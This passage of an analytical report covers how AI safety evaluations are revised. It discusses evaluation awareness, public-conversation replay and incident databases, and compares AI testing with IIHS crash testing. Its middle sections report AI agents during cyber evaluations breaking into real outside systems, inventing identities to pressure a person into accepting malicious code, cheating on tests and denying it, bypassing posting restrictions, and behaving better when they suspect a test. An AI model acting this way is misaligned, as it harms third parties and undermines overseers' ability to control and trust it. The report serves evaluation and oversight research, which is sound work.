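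The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this. Those that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Others thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, and succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. When Hsu and Arnesen told the models only that it was a test, the results didn't change significantly, but stating its purpose, correctly or incorrectly, changed them substantially. The test and real situations matched only approximately, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

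An outside experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gave a different result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line describing the task as part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". With the line added, the cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's rate barely changed. The two findings may be compatible, since the line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. The experiment was quick and covered only one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

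Testers can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that a model is worse than its score, because on the warnings test that would have made the estimate less accurate. OpenAI has started tracking the gap between tests and real use directly.

### What outsiders can do

Outside testers, who can't see OpenAI's private conversations, can replay public ones instead. WildChat is a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, gathered by researchers who offered people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their chats. OpenAI replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with its recent models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations.

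That is good enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to rank similar models reliably. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would behave better, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Without it, the average error on deception and similar behaviours rose from 2.5 to 3.1, although that difference could be due to chance.

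OpenAI notes that people now use AI differently, so old conversations may not bring out current problems. These conversations include little work by agents, and nobody has shown that they predict the behaviour of other companies' models. Outsiders also can't do the method's fifth step, because the real rates are private. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers publish their forecasts and the later results in system cards, which would let others see how accurate the forecasts were.

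Another option is to let outsiders assess the company's tests from inside. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from 13 November 2026, describes a six-week trial in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI's offices. They plan to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, and to report to both OpenAI and the public.

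## The cyber-test incidents of 2026 and what was changed after them

The danger that OpenAI avoids by simulating an agent's tools became real in 2026 during cyber evaluations, which measure how well a model can break into computers. Many of these are capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a practice system and find secret text, the flag. To measure a model's full ability, testers usually turn off the filters that stop the public from using it for attacks.

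In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet during one of these evaluations and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They took a limited amount of private data. METR later investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Anthropic's models got into real outside systems in four incidents. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open. At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project and invented several identities to press a real person into approving it. The attempt failed, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

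These exercises measured whether a model could break in. They did not measure whether it would stay inside the exercise when it got stuck.

### What testers already knew

There had been signs for months that models would overstep their limits. In March AISI published a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of the sealed environments testers run them in. In June METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated too often to be scored reliably. On 21 July AISI reported cheating in all its own cyber evaluations. Constantin (2026) adds in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the five models would not admit it when asked. Anthropic had described milder forms of reckless behaviour in its system cards, including a case in which Claude Mythos Preview searched for users' login details.

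OpenAI had the most direct warning. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. Staff told the model to post results only to the company's Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions and posted them on a public website. After several such cases, OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then restored limited access, several weeks before it published this account on 20 July.

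That revision came promptly after an incident, but it covered only staff use of one model. OpenAI had also invested in software that monitors models' written reasoning, but did not run it on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack.

Most of the earlier evidence concerned cheating, which testers had largely treated as a measurement problem. A model that leaves an exercise to look for the answer spoils the score, and if it has an internet connection, it may also damage someone else's computer. AISI had accepted that risk with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models became more capable.

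### When each body noticed

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems, and nobody notices |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, makes repairs and then resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
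| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–21 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it makes its part public |
| 25–28 July | Agents at AISI act against real people and organisations, until a security alert on the 28th |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents |
| 4 August | AISI discloses its incident |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |
| 9 September | Anthropic publishes its analysis of all four |

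OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes part of the delay to poor escalation. The problem was first noticed in late May, nearly eight weeks before the alert of 19 July, but nobody who could have stopped the evaluations understood it. The leaders who handled the outage on 5 July either did not know that agents had been communicating or did not grasp what it meant.

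AISI was much quicker. According to its *Incident Report*, staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and had stopped every run within an hour. But OpenAI (2026) had disclosed its own incident four days before AISI's agents first acted out of bounds, and AISI's runs still had open internet access. Four days gave AISI enough time to pause the evaluation, though not to redesign it.

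OpenAI and AISI learned of the problem through alerts from general security monitoring, and Anthropic found it by rereading old records. None of the three discovered it from its test scores.

### Six runs in 141,000 and ten in 122

Anthropic's first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, and the timing suggests that OpenAI's prompted it. Anthropic had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six runs. In four of those runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attempted the same exercise and attacked the same real target. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that the fictional company in the exercise shared its name with a real website.

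Six in 141,000 runs is about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. The two figures count different things, so the nearly 2,000-fold difference between them can't be taken at face value.

Anthropic counted cases in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real system. AISI counted actions outside the permitted scope, including failed attempts, and its most serious cases were failed attempts. By Anthropic's standard, AISI's total would be much lower, possibly zero. AISI also deliberately gave its agents internet access, while Anthropic searched transcripts of runs in which a model might have had it. A model can't attack an outsider without a working connection, and nobody has published how many of the 141,000 runs had one.

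AISI's runs also came from a single exercise comparing two practice networks, and 43 of the 122 used Claude Mythos 5, the model that misbehaved most. Some of the instructions were faulty because they put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in seven of ten Mythos 5 runs with these instructions, the model tried to attack that network anyway. The runs were not independent either, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

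Comparing models within AISI's exercise is more reliable. Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of 44. If the runs had been independent, chance would produce a gap as large as that between Mythos 5 and Sol only about one time in 50. But they weren't independent, because later agents built on what earlier ones had left behind, so the evidence is weaker than that. AISI warns that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

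### Searching only after an alarm

Anthropic's public record looked clean until 30 July, although one of the break-ins had happened six months earlier. A developer that has never searched its old transcripts will also have a clean record, whether or not its models have attacked anyone. Looking only after an alarm therefore creates a selection effect, in which the organisations that search hardest will tend to report the most incidents and may look the least safe.

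What reviewers find also depends on where they look. Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly, so it had an AI agent do the first search. The agent missed a set of transcripts from test runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August, including the transcript of the January incident, while gathering material for METR's upcoming investigation.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The search also provides little evidence about misbehaviour that did not involve internet access, because the software selected only transcripts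 with signs of it.

Anthropic's haste also affected its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that they believed they were in a simulation. It later reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, varying the evidence that the systems were real. Clearer evidence hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In September Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The company also said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model wrote.

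The right revision depends on the diagnosis. If only the network was at fault, fixing it would be enough. But if the model would also ignore signs that it might hurt someone, the suite needs a test for that.

### Changes in how the tests are run

Most of the early changes were to testing conditions. OpenAI is moving risky work into more isolated environments and has restricted their internet access. For models at least as capable as Sol, it now requires that reasoning be monitored in all evaluations and reinforcement learning that use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also paused reinforcement learning on the models it meant to release next and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

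AISI announced tighter network controls, monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. On 1 October, it posted an update on its security changes and the work that remained. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI has cut off internet access in capture-the-flag evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, responded to AISI's incident as well as Anthropic's own. Anthropic has since set conditions that outside partners must meet before they run an unreleased model without cyber safeguards. One partner had built all the exercises in Anthropic's four incidents.

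Better isolation would probably have prevented most of the harm. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been offline as intended. The evidence on monitoring is more mixed. OpenAI calculates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used findings from the investigation to improve a monitor for these kinds of behaviour, so this result is a generous estimate of how the system would do on the next incident. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour, but that a new monitor that reviews models' reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which worried the company most.

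Checking that tasks are solvable seems to take little effort by comparison, and the OpenAI case shows why it matters. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. But testers also need tasks that no model can yet do, and nobody may know in advance whether a very hard task has a solution. Solvable tasks would also not have removed the problem entirely, since some of AISI's agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed.

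One drawback of these changes is that an offline test may understate what an attacker could do with a model. AISI had allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it.

### Changes in what is tested

Anthropic had no warning from its pre-release audit of behaviour this severe. The company had never given a model a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. By 9 September, 41 days after its first disclosure, it had added one. It also built tasks that a model cannot complete without pushing at the limits of its environment, and a scenario based partly on the Hugging Face attack. Using another company's incident is sensible because it extends testing beyond the ways a company's own models have failed.

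OpenAI wrote a test to measure how readily a model compromises infrastructure during the evaluation that had gone wrong. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's software and instructions. That reduction is good for ChatGPT's users, but the July attack happened without that software and those instructions, so a test that included them would have given little warning of it.

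On 28 September, two months after its own alarm, AISI published a new simulated test of how often a model carries out a supply-chain attack without being asked. Such an attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with its cyber filters off completed such an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

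OpenAI had concluded the opposite that month, reporting that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. Both findings could be right, because OpenAI's covers many situations and AISI's covers a single high-stakes one. Completing an attack also requires skill, not just willingness, so a more capable model will complete a larger share of the attacks it starts, even if it doesn't start more. Publishing how often each model began an attack would help separate willingness from skill. AISI's result appeared 25 days after OpenAI published Astra's system card, too late for outsiders to consider it before the release.

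Tests of scope may since have blocked a release in practice, whatever their formal status. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. It's unclear whether OpenAI wrote these tests before July. It had written some tests of this kind by then, after pausing its long-running model, but its July and August posts do not mention GPT-6.1 Astra or connect those early tests with the later decision.

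### Why the newer models did better

Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident and tested newer models in the simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. On 23 October, Anthropic and AISI each published an analysis of the AISI incident. XenoSpectrum reports that the two analyses used different methods but agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models showed far less of the behaviour.

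Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the newer models' caution, but AISI says it can't rule out that they were cautious because they recognised that they were being evaluated.

Anthropic has some direct evidence for its view. It found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training, and that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rates of such reasoning among the production models it examined. However, the test measured how models reason about evidence, not whether they attack anyone, and a model might recognise that test too.

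One detail in Anthropic's September results complicates AISI's explanation. Whenever the newer models took a harmful action, they had first stated that their surroundings were simulated. Mythos 5 had also repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation while attacking real systems. In these runs, the models seem to have treated the belief that nothing was real as permission. Judging whether that belief restrained the newer models in other runs would require knowing how often they mentioned a test when they held back.

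As a rough calculation, suppose the newer models were as reckless as Mythos 5 except when they suspected a test, and then did no harm at all. They would have to suspect a test in 62.5% of runs to bring the harmful rate down from 80% to 30%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes Anthropic's own estimates from a different set of tests, in which the model's belief that it was being tested shaped a real choice in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. At 35%, the harmful rate would fall to 52%. That is a little over half of the observed drop, and training or something else would have to explain the rest. The true share could be higher in a cyber exercise, which is easy to recognise as artificial. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, also reports Anthropic's warning that models may detect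 tests more often than researchers believe. cheema complains that the company does not report whether such awareness makes its models behave better or worse.

The dispute seems testable. Anthropic has already varied the evidence Mythos 5 saw that its setting was real, and could do the same with its successors. If those models misbehave more as the setting becomes more convincing, AISI's suspicion is probably right; if they misbehave less, better training is the likelier explanation. Ideally, someone other than the developer would run the experiment, but outsiders may not get access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month. METR has access to Anthropic's staff and transcripts for its investigation of the four earlier incidents, and is due to review AISI's incident too.

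### Why a publicised incident makes a weak test later

Even if the October improvement is real, replaying the July incidents will become less informative with each new generation of models. Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others could study it, and the press covered all three cases widely, so later models will probably have this material in their training data. A model that can identify the incident being replayed can also infer the correct behaviour, so it may behave well in the replay but still misbehave in a situation that its training data does not cover.

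Developers also train models to avoid the failure, and OpenAI is expanding the training that rewards a model for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken. That is the right response to the incident, but after such training, a new model's good score on broken tasks shows mainly that it has learned to handle broken tasks. On 9 September, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which of its alignment tests it had built after training, and how one of them, which tempts the model to misbehave, related to the training and to the Hugging Face incident. Without such details, a reader can't tell whether a good result reflects general improvement or practice on similar cases.

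The replay may also make newer models look better than they are, as OpenAI's mental-health sets may have done, because Anthropic picked a scenario in which Mythos 5 had failed. That choice probably doesn't fully explain the newer models' better results, because Mythos 5 also did worst across the wider set of tests, which drew on incidents at other companies.

Opus 5's results help show whether publicity about the Mythos 5 incident affected how models did in the replay. ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives results for the model from 24 July, six days before Anthropic disclosed the incident. Opus 5 is therefore very unlikely to have read about it in training, yet it did about as well in the replay as Mythos 5.1. It may still have recognised the replay as some kind of test, but not as this particular incident. Any model trained on data from after the summer of 2026 might have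 read about the incident.

Keeping incidents secret would be a poor way to preserve them as tests. Anthropic's search and several of its new tests followed OpenAI's disclosure, and other developers can learn from both. Testers can publish what happened but keep their versions of the test private, each with a different setting and temptation. They can also use a new test before the incident becomes widely known. OpenAI did this with its long-running model, and found that better test results went with safer behaviour when staff used the model again. The evidence comes from the company itself and from limited use, but nobody outside had yet read about the failures behind the tests.

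## Incident databases and crash records as sources of new tests

Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI could turn the cyber incidents of 2026 into tests because they had detailed records of what their agents did. Testers who want to learn from harm elsewhere usually have to work from news stories and the public databases built on them. Road safety researchers have much better records and have been turning accidents into tests for decades.

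### How cases get into the AI Incident Database

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive, in 2018. He modeled it on aviation and nuclear power because both industries record their failures and learn from them. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that AI companies kept repeating the same mistakes because nobody had built a shared record.

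Anyone can submit a case, and a leaderboard of contributors encourages submissions. Editors then admit cases in which an AI system is "implicated" in an "alleged" harm or near harm to people, property or the environment, so an entry is not a finding that AI caused the harm. This rule is sensible for an archive, which would otherwise have to wait years for courts and investigators, but it leaves testers to work out the cause.

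The database's yearly total rose 55%, from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025. This doesn't show that AI became more dangerous, because the total doesn't account for how much people used AI. If use doubled in 2025, the number of incidents per use fell by 22%, but if use grew by only 20%, that number rose by 29%. The total could also have risen because more people submitted cases, or because the editors changed their criteria for admitting them, which McGregor says they are still refining after eight years.

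Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether to count a recurring failure as one incident or many. After the April 2025 update, GPT-4o gave flattering responses to a great many people over several days, and an archive could reasonably record that as a single incident.

### Sorting the cases automatically

A tester looking for every case of bad medical advice, for example, needs a way to sort the archive. The AIID hosts several classification schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label each incident from the AIID's reports under five schemes: the severity of ten types of harm, the risk level under the EU's AI Act, the cause, the broad risk domain (out of seven), and the narrower subdomain (out of 24).

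MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small trial of these labels. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately labelled the same ten incidents, then discussed their differences and agreed on final answers. MIT compared the labels from eight language models with those answers. For severity and EU risk level, which have ordered categories, it measured agreement using quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and large disagreements lower the score more than small ones. Before their discussion, the reviewers' agreement was only 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on EU risk level.

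On severity, cause and broad domain, several models matched the agreed answers at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. On EU risk level, four of the eight models did worse than chance. MIT then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations and suggest clearer instructions. With these instructions, Opus 4.6 reached the reviewers' level of agreement on all five schemes. It also gave the same label on repeated runs 94% of the time, compared with 69% for the least consistent model.

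MIT concludes that automatic labels are about as accurate as human ones, which seems generous. It improved the instructions using the same ten incidents it then scored them on, though it plans to hold back fresh cases in future. The comparison also probably favours the models, because answers that two people have discussed should contain fewer slips than one person's first attempt and so are easier to agree with. Comparing the models with a third reviewer would have been fairer.

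People's severity ratings have an agreement score of 0.31 with each other, so a severity label isn't reliable just because it matches theirs. A tester could use the domain labels to find cases worth reading, but should not use the severity labels to decide which tests to write first.

### Which harms get reported

Suppose screening software wrongly rejects 1,000 job applicants and driverless taxis have 100 crashes. If people report 5% of the rejections and 60% of the crashes, a database will contain 50 rejections and 60 crashes. Crashes will look more common, although there were ten times as many rejections. A tester who allocated tests in proportion to reports would give 55% of them to crashes, which make up 9% of the events.

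Dividing each incident count by its reporting rate would correct for underreporting, but this requires knowing the rate. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator. For most harms from AI, nobody seems to know the rate even roughly. Changes in reporting can also look like changes in safety. If the share of rejections that people report rises from 5% to 10%, the count doubles even though the software is no worse.

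Press attention strongly affects which incidents reach the public databases. The OECD's incident monitor finds its cases in reputable media, and the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection, defines an incident as an event that becomes public. A chatbot's bizarre advice makes a better news story than a slightly unfair credit score. The interests of the people who submit cases also affect what is recorded. Wei and Heim note that most of the AIID's top contributors came from civil society, so the archive probably reflects what campaigners and researchers watch for.

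Sidhu and colleagues point out that companies may be unable to detect harms with diffuse effects unless the people affected report them. But some victims don't know that AI harmed them. A rejected applicant, for example, may never learn that software made the decision. People who do know often complain to someone who won't pass the complaint on. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency.

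Editors are also probably less likely to hear of a case covered only by a local newspaper in a language they don't read. The AIID has built tools for reporting in several languages, but it is hard to say how much they help.

Near misses are especially likely to go unreported because they have no victim to complain and give journalists little to write about. They may also be the largest source of useful cases. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, an archive mostly of harms leaves out most of the events that testers could learn from.

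### What a test needs from a report

To turn an incident into a test, a tester has to recreate the situation, run a model in it and decide whether the result is acceptable. This takes five things, and incident reports are a poor source for most of them. The table draws on the reporting template that Sidhu and colleagues propose and on the official forms they review.

| What the tester needs | What a report usually provides |
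|---|---|
| The prompt | The proposed template asks what the system did, but has no field for what the user typed |
| The context: earlier messages, tools and permissions | The template asks about use, autonomy and tools, but not for the conversation |
| The model version | The template requires it, though a news story may name only the product |
| The cause | Early reports offer suspected causes, and a firm answer may come later or never |
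| A pass mark | Nothing, because the tester has to choose one |

One user told GPT-4o that they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. A screenshot of that exchange would show the last message and the reply, but not any earlier messages, the system prompt or anything ChatGPT remembered about the user. A tester could invent these, but if a new model then behaved well, it might be because the invented version left out whatever had caused the failure.

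The model version matters because a tester should first run the test on the old model to check that it catches the original fault. If the old model passes, the test is probably wrong. This check becomes impossible once the developer has withdrawn that model.

Even with a faithful reconstruction of an incident, a tester may need hundreds of attempts to reproduce a rare failure. A single incident report shows that a failure can happen but not how often, and the tester needs that rate to set a sensible pass mark.

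Sidhu and colleagues recommend that companies record inputs, outputs, model versions and settings in their own monitoring logs. If companies did this, most of the missing details would exist, though outsiders still could not see them. Companies have good reason to be careful with such logs, because people tell chatbots private things and researchers have shown that attackers can sometimes identify people from anonymised data. To protect privacy, a company could publish a synthetic conversation that triggers the same failure. Someone with access to the original would need to confirm that the two were similar enough.

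### Why companies keep the details

Wei and Heim break the design of a reporting system into seven choices: its goal, who reports to whom, what types of incident it covers, how close an event must come to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report. The goal affects most of the other choices. A system can help an industry learn from failures or hold companies responsible for them, but few systems do both well, because people who fear a fine will not volunteer candid accounts of their mistakes.

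Aviation deals with this with separate systems. Its best-known voluntary system takes confidential reports from people in the industry, and NASA runs it because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes names, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. But when US railways copied it, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part, since developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to disclose technical details.

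The AIID is meant to help people learn from incidents, but it can't offer companies such protections. McGregor thinks companies don't contribute mainly because they fear lawsuits, since a frank internal account of what went wrong would help a claimant's lawyer. He suggests that a company's own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to its liability. This could produce good tests inside the company, but other developers would not learn from them and might repeat the mistake, which the database was meant to prevent. He recommends that governments start with security incidents, where reporting is already accepted practice. Some laws require reporting, but mainly for the most serious events.

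### How crash investigators found a missing test

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, has rated cars by crashing them since 1995. In its original frontal test, a car hits a barrier at 40 mph, with the barrier overlapping 40% of the car's width. Within about a decade, the test was close to saturated because most models earned the top rating, "good".

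Zuby (2009), in *Full Frontal Crashes*, explained that IIHS had started to examine how people were still dying in well-rated cars. He and a colleague, Brumbelow, reviewed the cases of 116 people who were seriously injured in frontal crashes from 2000 to 2006. All of them had been sitting in the front of well-rated cars and were recorded as wearing seat belts. In 24% of the cases, the impact was a "small overlap", meaning that it struck the outer edge of the car and mostly missed the two long rails that absorb the energy of a crash.

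NHTSA, the US government's road safety agency, reviewed 122 fatal frontal crashes and reached a similar conclusion. Many of the crashes were too severe to survive. In the rest, the main problem was that the car's structure did not meet the other object squarely, for instance because the car hit a pole or struck another vehicle at a corner. Both reviews used the same national collection of investigated crashes, so they may share cases and aren't fully independent.

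IIHS focused on what the test had missed by studying only people who were badly hurt in cars that had passed it. AI testers could do the same by studying incidents in which the model had done well on the relevant safety test. Public reports make this difficult because they rarely include the model's test scores.

IIHS next needed a single test that could represent many different crashes. *Development of a Frontal Small Overlap Crashworthiness Evaluation Test* (2013) cites a detailed study of 21 real small-overlap crashes, which fell into three groups: collisions with a fixed object such as a tree, head-on collisions with an oncoming vehicle, and collisions with an oncoming vehicle at a slight angle. IIHS then ran 16 test crashes, using three car models in up to six arrangements each. The Volvo S60 did best in every arrangement it was tested in. This suggested, though from a small sample,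 that a design that protects people in one kind of small-overlap crash will help in the others. IIHS chose a rigid barrier, a 25% overlap and a speed of 40 mph, and introduced the test in 2012.

AI testers could write several versions of an incident, with different settings and wording, and check whether models rank in the same order on each. If they don't, a good score on one version is weak evidence that a model would do well on the others. This check would cost less than the same check in car safety, because AI testers seldom have to wreck a car.

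### The side that nobody tested

Only about 10% of the vehicles that IIHS first tested for protection in small overlap crashes earned a good rating, and 40% were rated poor. Car makers responded quickly, and by 2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles. Nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating.

IIHS's small overlap crash test struck the driver's side, because every car has a driver but the passenger seat is often empty. *Small overlap gap* (IIHS, 2016) describes tests on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only one would have earned a good rating for passenger protection, while three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the worst performer, the 2015 Toyota RAV4, the structure intruded 13 inches further into the passenger's side than into the driver's.

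Weaker structure on the passenger's side explains only some of the lower ratings. Three of the seven vehicles had fairly similar structural performance on both sides, and one of these missed a good rating because a dummy's head slid between two airbags. The other four had substantially more intrusion on the passenger's side. Two of those four looked symmetrical even after engineers removed the bumper covers, so inspection would not have revealed the weakness.

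The makers had not cheated, since IIHS had encouraged them to start with the driver's side if that meant improving more vehicles sooner. IIHS also ran the older 40% test on two of the SUVs and found little difference between the sides. It thinks this is because countries where drivers sit on the right run that test on the opposite side, so makers of international models have a reason to strengthen both.

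IIHS began testing the passenger's side in 2017. Private versions of an AI test could similarly show whether a developer has fixed a fault or only prepared for the public one. For sycophancy, the public test might involve a user who has stopped taking medication, and a private version might involve a user who is about to put their savings into a hopeless business.

### How many lives the test saved

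*IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) compared drivers in police-reported frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020. Drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor, after adjusting for differences such as the driver's age and the car's weight. The reduction was 11% for acceptable cars and 5% for marginal ones, although the 5% could be due to chance.

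The new designs probably reduce deaths in small-overlap crashes by more than the 12% seen across all frontal crashes. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) explains that the federal crash databases don't identify small-overlap crashes, so the study had to include every kind of frontal impact. If small overlaps account for about a quarter of the deaths and the new designs help only in those crashes, those deaths would have to fall by roughly half to produce a 12% fall overall.

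*Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) used such comparisons to estimate how many more people would have died if the share of cars with good ratings had stayed where it was when each test began. By this method, the driver-side small-overlap test saved 3,592 lives up to 2024 and the passenger-side test saved 185. The passenger-side figure is low partly because the test is newer and the seat is often empty. All the front, side and roof tests together saved an estimated 48,352 lives.

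These figures are probably too high for the small-overlap tests. Schumacher and colleagues assume that cars rated good cut deaths by 20% for belted occupants and 25% for unbelted ones, compared with all lower-rated cars. They made few adjustments for who drives which car. Using the 12% from the adjusted study in their formula would reduce the estimate of 3,592 to somewhat under 2,000. The researchers also credit IIHS with every increase in the share of cars rated good, although makers might have made some improvements anyway. IIHS was also assessing its own programme. Even so, a test that saved only 1,000 people would have been well worth adding.

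IIHS also retires tests. It dropped its roof-strength test in 2022, once almost all vehicles were earning good ratings and federal standards required nearly as much strength.

### What AI records lack

US crash researchers use two kinds of records. One is a census of fatal crashes on public roads, which includes vehicle identification numbers that identify the exact model and year. Researchers use vehicle registrations and police reports to measure vehicle use and convert the census counts into rates. The other is a much smaller sample of crashes that investigators have studied closely. Researchers could use the large databases to check whether well-rated cars had fewer deaths, but not to identify small-overlap crashes, which they discovered by reading the detailed cases.

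AI has no public equivalent of either. A company can collect the figures itself, as OpenAI did when it measured bad replies per 100,000 in a random sample of conversations. But Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) notes that private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems perform after release. Outside researchers therefore can't calculate a rate for one company's models or compare rates across companies.

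For AI incidents, a detailed sample like those kept for crashes looks easier to copy than a census. Full transcripts and exact model versions from a hundred or so serious incidents would probably help test writers more than thousands of press summaries. The incidents would have to be sampled in a way that didn't depend on press coverage, and investigators would need access to company logs.

Even then, causes would be harder to establish than in car crashes, where an investigator can see from the wreck which part failed. When someone comes to harm after months of talking to a chatbot, it may be impossible to say how much the chatbot contributed, and if the person dies, the death record won't mention the chatbot.

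Car researchers also have more time than AI testers. IIHS introduced its test three years after the 2009 study and published evidence of fewer deaths 11 years after that. Cars stay on the road long enough for such evidence to be useful, but OpenAI went through four versions of its main reasoning model between August 2025 and March 2026. AI testers need outcomes they can measure within weeks, such as the real conversations OpenAI used to check its GPT-5.4 forecasts.

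## Rules that say when to test again: company frameworks, the EU code and state laws

IIHS reviewed its frontal crash test voluntarily, and most of the AI developers and institutes described so far also chose when to revise their tests. Some written rules now exist. Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks, and the European Union and several US states have passed laws that build on these frameworks.

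A rule can call for new testing after a fixed interval, after a jump in capability or computing power, before a new release or use, or after an incident. Each trigger has a weakness. A dangerous model can appear between two scheduled rounds of tests, and a jump prompts testing only if somebody notices it. Tests tied to a release can miss models that a company uses only internally. Testing after an incident comes too late to prevent the first harm.

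It also matters whether a rule requires developers to rerun their existing tests or revise them. Even if OpenAI had rerun its whole suite on GPT-4o every day in April 2025, it would have had no score for sycophancy, because the suite had no test for it. Nearly all the rules below concern running tests or reporting results.

### What the companies have promised

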